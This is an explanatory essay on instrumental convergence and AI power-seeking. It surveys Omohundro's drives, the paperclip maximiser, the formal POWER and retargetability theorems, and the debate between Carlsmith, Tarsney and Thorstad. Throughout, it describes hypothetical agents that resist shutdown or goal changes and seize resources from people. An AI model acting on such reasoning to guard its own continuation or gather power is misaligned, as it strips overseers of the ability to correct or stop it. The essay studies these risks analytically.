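# Why AI agents might seek power and resources, and what the jungle model says about who controls whom

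## What does it mean to say that an AI would seek power?

In AI risk research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means to influence the world. The usual reason for expecting it is instrumental convergence, the claim that some things, such as staying switched on or holding resources, help with so many different goals that a capable system would have a reason to pursue them whatever task its makers gave it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this claim its standard form between 2008 and 2012. On their account, an AI could come into conflict with people without malice, while doing a task as ordinary as making paperclips. Philosophers have since disputed how far the claim goes, and at least one economist has asked what an AI would need before it could take anything from anyone.

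### Agents and their goals

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), describes an artificial agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions fits this description poorly. The model and a program together behave much more like an agent if the program gives the model an objective, has it draw up a plan, carries out the plan and feeds back the results. Tarsney expects developers to build more and more such systems, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can do work that people now do.

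Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, treats words like "wants" and "believes" as metaphors that need not imply an inner life. In his view, a system able to follow a complex course of action towards its objective will act as if it had wants and beliefs, and the arguments depend only on its acting this way.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent reach a final goal. If someone learns to drive so that she can visit her mother, the visits are her final goal and getting a licence is an instrumental one. She might well drop the lessons if her mother moved in next door.

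Most actions have uncertain results, so an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard method comes from economics. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest sum.

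Omohundro's favourite example, a chess robot, shows how an instrumental goal can follow from this arithmetic. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins (the figures here are invented). It expects to win 100 games this year if it keeps running, and it puts the chance that its owner will unplug it tonight at 50%. If it leaves the plug unguarded, its expected number of wins is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Guarding the plug would use up time in which it could have won 10 games, but would cut the chance of losing power to 10%, so its expected number of wins would be 0.9 × 90 = 81. The robot therefore guards the plug, although its utility function contains nothing about survival. If guarding took up the time needed to win 60 games instead, the expected number of wins would be only 0.9 × 40 = 36, and the robot would leave the plug unguarded.

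### How Omohundro and Bostrom reached instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007) named four "drives" that self-improving AI systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), attributes drives to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design and defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

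Omohundro derived them by starting with self-modification. In his talk presenting the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a system which rewrites its own software changes everything it does afterwards, so the effects of both improvements and mistakes are permanent. A system that could foresee this would want to improve itself, but carefully. It would first study its own workings and spell out its present goals so that later versions kept serving them.

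Omohundro used a theorem from the foundations of economics to argue that an agent risks losing resources for nothing if its choices are not consistent with maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up any better off by his own standards. Market competition and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that rivals already exploit, but an AI inspecting its own design could look for all of them in advance. Self-improving systems would therefore become more like the rational agents of economics textbooks, which have reason to protect themselves, their utility functions and their resources.

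This is probably the weakest step. Bostrom later observed that an agent which never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker, or which refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of making them consistent. Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption, but he is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation must produce it. Much of the case still holds without this assumption, though. The chess robot has a reason to guard its plug as long as it has a goal, a little foresight and an owner who might unplug it.

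Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the claim more generally, without relying on self-improvement. Some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought "drive" was an unhelpful word for this because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, filing a tax return averts trouble for people with almost any aim, but nobody has a drive to do it.

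Survival is the most obvious convergent goal. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. But a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and losing one copy may hardly matter if others keep pursuing the same goal.

That is why Bostrom considered keeping one's final goals in a sense more basic than staying alive. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an owner who tried to make it care about draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. Both writers allowed exceptions. An agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Omohundro added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a system facing destruction would accept a change that saved part of its goals rather than lose everything.

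Self-improvement and information form another group. Better reasoning and knowledge tend to produce better decisions of any kind, but they take time and effort to acquire, and an agent with good advisers may not need them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He expected the incentive to self-improve to be very strong in the special case of an agent with open-ended goals and a real chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Still, whether AI agents would seek self-improvement is disputed, as the title of Salib's paper shows.

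Resources such as matter, energy and computing capacity, and the technology for using them, are also useful for almost any project. If other agents hold these resources, Omohundro wrote, a system will have a motive to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument so far does not settle whether an agent would trade or use one of the other methods. Bostrom supposed that mature technology would make expansion take so little effort that even an agent that cared about only one planet would gather material from far beyond it to build defences and computers. But he added that an agent without such technology may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort, and that an agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic problems that nobody yet understood well.

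The claim also applies to most goals, but not all. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Neither would have much reason to grow.

### The paperclip maximiser and the control problem

Bostrom had already given the field its best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a collectively written encyclopaedia entry, the example works because paperclips stir so little emotion in readers,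 while a goal like curing cancer or winning a war would involve their own feelings.

In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans retells the story of an engineer who switches on an AI that can learn better ways to make paperclips. Those methods need materials, so the AI takes materials away from every other use. People object and try to stop it. If they succeed, there will be fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to secure its own survival. People, who were already competing with it for metal and energy, are now also a threat to it.

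Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously help. Gans notes that an AI told to make a set number might consider the risk that people would use them up. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it could recount them, check each one against the specification, and gather more resources for further checks, becoming slightly more certain each time. His argument holds only if checking takes nothing that matters to the agent and no other action looks better to it. If resources are hard to get or checking carries its own risks, making 32 paperclips may be enough.

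Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine would not necessarily reject making paperclips as pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. The thesis can be true even if there are moral truths and a fully rational being would be moved by them, because a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps those truths or responds to them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't tell us how likely an actual AI is to have a bad goal. Bostrom also suggests that simple goals, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

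Together the two theses give rise to the control problem, which is how to keep an agent more capable than its maker from acting against its maker's interests. Good behaviour during testing gives only limited assurance that an agent won't do this. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as that yields more digits. If destroying humanity would yield more, it would immediately start acting against people, with the same goal as before. Tarsney therefore treats the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the goals people want it to have) as a separate premise, which holds only if makers find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained the unwanted tendency out of it. He is unsure whether this will prove true.

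Convergence can also work in people's favour. If agents tend to keep their final goals, a superintelligence that really cared about people from the start would resist losing that concern as strongly as a paperclip maximizer would resist losing its own goal. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2003 and thought it made the choice of the first goal even more important.

### Three things called power

As Tarsney remarks, the word "power" plays little explicit part in the founding papers of Omohundro and Bostrom. Later writers used it to cover all the goals those papers list, because an agent must survive to influence anything, and knowledge and resources let it influence more. The term is convenient, but people use it to mean at least three different things.

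An AI's power can mean three things. The first is the range of outcomes it can bring about (power as options). The second is control of resources such as money, energy and computers. The third is the ability to override other agents, by taking what they hold or stopping what they do.

Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a jammed junction, where a millionaire in his car and a student on her bicycle are waiting. The millionaire has far more resources than the other two combined. The officer can override them both, though she can do little except start and stop traffic. For the next fifteen minutes the student has the most options, because once the officer waves her on she can cut through the park to the library, the station or home, while the car stays stuck. Over a year, the millionaire's money would buy him more options than the student has. Resources, control over others and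 options tend to go together in the long run, so it is easy to switch between these three meanings of power without noticing.

An AI agent can widen its options without overriding anyone, for example by renting more computers from willing owners at the market price. Evidence that most goals favour having more options is therefore not yet evidence that they favour overriding people. The superintelligence Bostrom described in 2003 had both kinds of power, since it could bring about almost any outcome and block anyone who interfered, but he stipulated this by imagining it as unrivalled.

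The argument that leads from a harmless goal to a loss of human control needs these different kinds of power at different points. It starts with the claim that many final goals favour power, which several researchers have tried to prove for power in the sense of having options. It then claims that a stronger agent takes what it wants from a weaker one. Gans examined this step using the jungle model, an economic model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which agents get goods by strength instead of trade. In such a world, he writes, people can control an AI unless it has power over them, in which case it can control them. But an AI must first gain that strength, which uses resources that could have gone into paperclips and may involve switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI might overpower the first, which would then have its own control problem, so Gans concluded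 that the first might prefer not to build the stronger AI. The least settled part of the argument is whether the need to gain strength would hold the AI back, and whether people would then still be in control.

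## Can it be proved that most goals favour power?

Researchers have proved several versions of the claim, nearly all for power in the sense of having options. The proofs concern idealised agents and use different definitions of a goal, power and "most". The word "most" is hard to define because there are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can simply count the ones that favour power. Most of the proofs get round this by comparing a goal with its rearrangements, which are the goals that attach the same rewards to different outcomes.

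### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems on this question. They concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent is in one state and takes an action, and a rule gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to every state s and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

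The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. V(R, s) is the largest discounted total that an agent with reward function R can expect if it starts in state s. An optimal policy is one that achieves this expected total.

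One philosophical view holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turned this into a formula by averaging V over the goals an agent might have, with two corrections:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

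Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever, so its discounted rewards are r, γr, γ²r and so on, which add up to r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. A doorway from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With a choice of k states, the POWER is k/(k + 1).

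Even a switched-off agent has a POWER of 1/2, because some goals give the shutdown state a high value. The measure is only meant for comparing states, and it depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewarded shutdown and nothing else, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that a state has more POWER for most distributions, and they used rearrangement to do this.

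### Counting goals by rearranging them

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes their main example as a choice between shutting down, entering a room on the left and entering a room on the right. In a simplified version, a very patient agent stands in a corridor and can settle permanently in the one shutdown state, in one of two states in the left room, or in one of three in the right room. Because the agent is so patient, rewards collected on the way hardly matter, and it heads for whichever of the six states has the highest reward.

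Suppose the six rewards are the numbers 1 to 6. There are 720 ways to arrange them among the states, and any given state gets the 6 in 120 of them.

| Where the agent settles | States | POWER on entering | Arrangements that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 120 of 720 |
| Left room | 2 | 2/3 | 240 of 720 |
| Right room | 3 | 3/4 | 360 of 720 |

The same proportions hold if the rewards are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/6, the left room with probability 2/6 and the right room with probability 3/6. The agent avoids shutdown with probability 5/6 because only one of the six states is shutdown.

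The agent's choice depends on its patience. An agent with γ = 0 would care only about its next state, which is shutdown, the left doorway or the right doorway. If the rewards for all three came from the same distribution, it would pick each with probability 1/3.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a goal its orbit. In their sense, "most" goals favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many goals favour the first as favour the second. To prove that most goals favour going right, they swapped rewards between the rooms. If a goal makes the left room better than the right, exchanging the rewards of the two left-hand states with those of two right-hand states moves the best reward to the right room, so the new goal favours going right. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so each goal that favours left has its own partner that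 favours right, and every orbit has at least as many goals that favour right as favour left.

The swap works because the right room contains a copy of the left one. In general, one state contains a copy of another if, after some states swap labels, every pattern of future visits available from the second is also available from the first. Turner and colleagues proved that the state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. They also proved that an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal, provided the agent cannot reach the places in question by any other route. The reverse claim is false if the larger set of options contains a useful one with no counterpart in the smaller set.

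The proviso about other routes restricts the result to choices that are hard to undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the states' POWER can differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing by making a move it can reverse in one step. The result applies most naturally to shutdown, because the agent cannot reverse it.

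Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues added a result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For most reward functions, such an agent doesn't end up in a given resting state if it could reach at least two others. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a nearby ghost leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while a player who gets away can still reach thousands of other endings. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's normal score.

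Even in this model, an agent sometimes does better by choosing the position with less power. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a position from which the agent can settle in any of three states, and going north-east leads to a position with only two of those three. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a very patient agent, the northern position has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one has 2/3. But going north is optimal only a third of the time, because going north-east is a shorter route to the two shared states.

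The theorems also give every rearrangement of a goal the same weight, although developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and replied only that a goal free of bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. They conjectured, but did not prove, that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense.

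### Resources in places the agent does not care about

An older model deals with resources directly. In 2016 Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, set out to put Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, models a world of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it does there determines which resources it will have at the next step.

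Suppose the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in one of these regions. The agent then has no reason of its own to leave the region as it is, and has a reason to take whatever it could use elsewhere. To take an invented example, if the region holds 10 tonnes of metal and extracting it uses up 3, the agent gains 7 tonnes for the regions it cares about. If extracting it would use up 12, the agent leaves the metal in the ground.

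Indifference is enough to produce harm in this model, so it matches the paperclip story more closely than the building with its rooms does. But it relies on more specific assumptions. Tarsney points out that the model has special rules for how regions change and how resources generate more resources, so it offers only limited support for a claim about a wide range of situations. The conclusion also depends heavily on how many resources extraction uses up. If people live in the neglected region and defend it, that includes the resources needed to overcome them.

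### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents seldom find the optimal policy. In principle there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggested measuring power by what an agent can achieve with the best policy it knows. Suppose an agent has five possible final states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. If it acts at random, its power by this measure is 1/2. If it knows how to reach three of the states, its power is 3/4, and if it knows how to reach all five, its power is 5/6. So an agent can gain power just by learning about its surroundings.

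*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its decision-maker is any procedure that takes a setting θ (theta) and produces a probability for each outcome. The setting could be a utility function, the reward function a developer uses in training, or a number. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

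If n different rearrangements each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and always produce different new settings, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. In the building, let A be shutdown and B the other five states. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, that reward can be swapped with any of the other five states' rewards, and each swap sends the agent somewhere other than shutdown. So n is 5, and the settings that favour the other states outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least five to one. The earlier theorems established only that the settings favouring shutdown could not outnumber the rest.

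Very crude procedures pass this test. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples reads a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another picks a final state at random. In the building, this second procedure would end up outside the shutdown state five times in six, although no goal affects its choice. "Tends to seek power" therefore describes where a procedure ends up under most of its settings, not necessarily what the agent is trying to do. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

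Their argument about training is more interesting. It uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other treasure. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward for objects elsewhere, so it is not retargetable in this game. Suppose another algorithm can explore the next three rooms. If it stays in the first room, which has a key but no sword, the reward for a key must be higher than the reward for a sword. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword.

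Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. A developer wants a method that can produce an agent for cleaning rooms today and one for a very different job tomorrow, and a method that flexible can also produce agents whose tasks require power. They say their results do not apply or are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over immediate actions, such as which button to press first, and not over final outcomes.

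### Agents that people have trained

These results don't settle how training affects an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two DeepMind researchers, address that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start by observing that an agent's behaviour in training usually fits more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so an agent that did well might have learned to value either the coin or the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

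They then place the trained agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. The agent can't reach any state from training from there, and no reward is negative. Some of the reachable states are recurrent, which means the agent can keep returning to them. Let v be the agent's expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9, v is 10 for a state that the agent enters on its next step and never leaves, but only about 0.4 if the agent needs 31 steps to get there. The proof uses only recurrent states with a v above 1, and patient agents have more of these.

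In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward, a, only once, while a recurrent state with reward b is worth v × b, where v is more than 1. If shutting down is optimal, a must be at least v × b, and therefore greater than b. Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state worth v × a and shutdown worth only b, so the agent carries on.

Neither state came up in training, so the new goal is still in the training-compatible set after the swap. If there are n suitable recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that do not. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is 75% with three suitable states and 99% with 99.

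Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that training gives the agent a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random, with equal probability, from all the goals compatible with training. It also assumes that the new situation is cut off from everything in training. This last assumption matters most, because it means that training puts no limit on the rewards of the new states. An agent that had learned to value coins would presumably go on valuing them in a new level, so its rewards there could not be freely swapped between states. The theorem therefore applies where training has left the agent's goal completely open. How often that happens depends on actual training, and Krakovna and Kramar call for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

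### Power without a reward at every step

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards adding up over time. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram in which some branching points are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in one of at least three possible final outcomes. A lottery is a list of probabilities for these outcomes, such as a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second. Each choice makes a set of lotteries available, one for every plan the agent could follow from there. Tarsney compares the power that two choices give by comparing their sets of lotteries.

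He represents ignorance about the agent's goal by giving the agent a random utility function. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how probable the function is, so no outcome is favoured in advance. Every range of utilities must have some chance of occurring, and there must be zero chance that the agent is completely indifferent between the outcomes. He does not require the utilities to be independent or to follow any particular distribution. When two choices have equal expected utility, the agent picks at random.

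Instrumental convergence comes in three strengths. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one of which gives more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to pick that option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it picks it with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the conditions above.

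Tarsney's simplest notion of power is inclusion, where one choice gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proved that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent with more lotteries to choose from can always do at least as well, and for some utility functions it does better. For others, the extra lotteries are useless, and the agent in effect picks between the two choices at random.

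Survival roughly fits this definition. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it.

Interiority is more demanding. It requires the larger set to surround the smaller one, so that the agent could take any lottery in the smaller set, shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, and still be inside the larger set. Suppose one choice leads to three outcomes with a probability of one third each, and another lets the agent start from those probabilities and move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one of these outcomes to another will make the second choice, because it can then shift probability towards the outcome it prefers.

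Power as interiority is therefore absolutely convergent. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. This is part of Tarsney's answer to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who complains that some definitions of power make convergence true but uninteresting. Money, energy and computing capacity would give an agent this kind of power if they helped with every goal, though Tarsney grants that this is an idealisation.

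In real choices, the outcomes available on one path almost never include all those available on another, since taking one path usually closes off something the other would have left open. So Tarsney tried permuted inclusion, which lets outcomes swap labels before the comparison, as when the left room fitted inside the right one after relabelling. Power in this sense is only weakly convergent, and he uses a three-outcome example to show why.

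- Going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third.
- Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, or any mixture of them. One gives chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of the two lotteries for going down. Going down therefore gives more power, because it offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery plus a second lottery. Let u₁ and u₂ be the agent's utilities for the first two outcomes. The third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The expected utility of going up exceeds that of the first lower lottery by (u₁ − u₂)/6 and that of the second by (u₁ − u₂)/3. The agent therefore goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and goes down whenever it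 prefers the second. Both preferences are equally likely, so it chooses the path with more power only half the time, since the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

Strict convergence holds again if the relabelled copy lies in the interior of the larger set, with room on every side. Comparing sets through a relabelled copy is more flexible than requiring plain inclusion or interiority, and an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to favour the larger set.

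### Why power cannot rank every option

All four of these notions leave many pairs of choices unranked. Tarsney proved that any ranking that covers every pair will sometimes place one option above another even though agents with random goals are more likely to choose the second. So no score can fill the gaps correctly, including the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability that the agent could give to that set.

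His proof uses two kinds of power that agents value differently. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, prefers the first power, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for only one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second power, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

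Neither choice gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do. Most agents will strike out an outcome if most random goals are of the first kind, and raise one if most are of the second. The formula of Turner and colleagues gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals, and for Tarsney that choice is what is in doubt. Some of an agent's choices can be predicted from power alone, but predicting others requires knowing something about where its goals came from.

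It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when the prize is very large. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, so no agent could expect to do better in any other position. Nobody is likely to have this much power, but small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in its expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an agent would try for it depends on its chance of success and on how well it expects to do without trying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.4 without trying should try if its chance of success is above 40%, while one that expects 0.95 would need a chance above 95%.

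So Tarsney thinks the convergence of power would be most informative about AI agents with a good chance of such dominance. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like today's, where many parties hold power, none can hope to hold all of it, and anyone who tries to gain more runs serious risks.

Several agents can hold absolute power at once. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one friend can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't block it. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself also means disempowering others, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand this either.

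## Would an agent act on that reason, and how far would it go?

An agent that would benefit from more power may still not seek it, because other actions would serve its goals better or because it objects to what acquiring power would involve. The theorems about most goals therefore support only part of the argument that AI systems will take power from people.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), set out a leading version of the whole argument. As the philosopher David Thorstad restates it, it makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

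1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents that are powerful enough to matter.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
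6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In Carlsmith's own version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. He gives each premise a probability and multiplies them to get the probability of the conclusion. If all six premises were 80% likely (not his figures), the conclusion would be about 26% likely. He tries not to rely on the idea that agents maximise a utility function, and he is less concerned than some earlier writers with an AI that rapidly improves itself and comes to dominate the world.

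Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support two claims. He expects misaligned agents to seek power because power is useful for so many goals. He also expects alignment to be difficult, partly because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not serve. Thorstad thinks convergence is too weak to support either claim.

### Useful, worth pursuing, worth a catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad separates these and adds a claim about degree:

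- **Goal realization:** some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe.

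Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people, Thorstad included, pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people wouldn't want to even if they expected to succeed.

An agent with no moral objection to seeking resources might still not seek them because of what it would have to give up. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at a much lower cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so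 calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right. A machine that can earn in an afternoon what takes a person forty years gives up less time, whatever its goal, although how much it minds losing the afternoon does depend on that goal.

Catastrophic goal pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith's argument needs. He requires only that some misaligned agents seek power and, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), that their power-seeking disempower humanity "in aggregate". For example, a thousand trading systems might each gain control of a little more of the economy without any of them wanting to control all of it. The argument therefore depends less on extreme motives, but it needs a reason to expect many small gains to add up, when the systems might also compete with one another or meet resistance.

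The two sides also want different amounts of evidence. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Thorstad thinks a risk that now receives so much money and political attention should have a correspondingly strong argument.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad has three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. First, he argues that the theorems concern a different part of the argument. They suggest that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. On that point, Turner and colleagues had only their conjecture about resources.

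Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap. The first is that an agent needs as many resources as it can get to keep its options open. But it might not value its options enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them, and losing people could itself reduce its options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The second is to define power so that an agent with more options has more power, but an agent could use that kind of power to help people or save the whales if those were its goals.

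The objection is fair, but resisting shutdown is already a small way of overriding someone. When Omohundro's chess robot guards its plug, it takes a decision away from its owner. If the owner then tries to disable it with an axe, the robot has a reason to guard against that too, so the conflict could grow even if the robot doesn't want to rule anyone. How far it grows would depend on how determined the owner is and whether the robot has an easier way to avoid shutdown, such as moving to another machine.

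Thorstad next objects that redescribing the options can change the result. In the building with two rooms, shutdown was one of six places to settle, so a very patient agent avoided it with probability 5/6. Suppose the builders replace shutdown with ten linked, harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland. Ten of the 15 places to settle are now in Dreamland, so by the same method of counting, the agent enters it with probability 10/15, or 2/3. With 95 harmless states, the probability would be 95%.

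If this reasoning is sound, makers can deal with the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. If it isn't, that is probably because a sophisticated agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, and hardly different from shutdown. We could then infer little about what the agent prefers from the number of states, which would undermine the original count as well.

A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences that matter to the agent. The world would contain the same number of paperclips whichever dream state a paperclip maximiser was in. If all ten states have the same reward, they count as one place, and the probability of entering Dreamland falls back to 1/6. This saves the result, but only by assuming that the agent cares about the outside world.

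Tarsney's simplest result avoids this difficulty because it doesn't count outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent can't do worse by taking it, however finely anyone divides up the outcomes. This result doesn't apply in the building, since an agent that enters a room can no longer reach Dreamland. It would apply if the agent could put off the decision, because waiting would keep both the rooms and every dream state available. A random agent would then be more likely to wait than to enter Dreamland at once.

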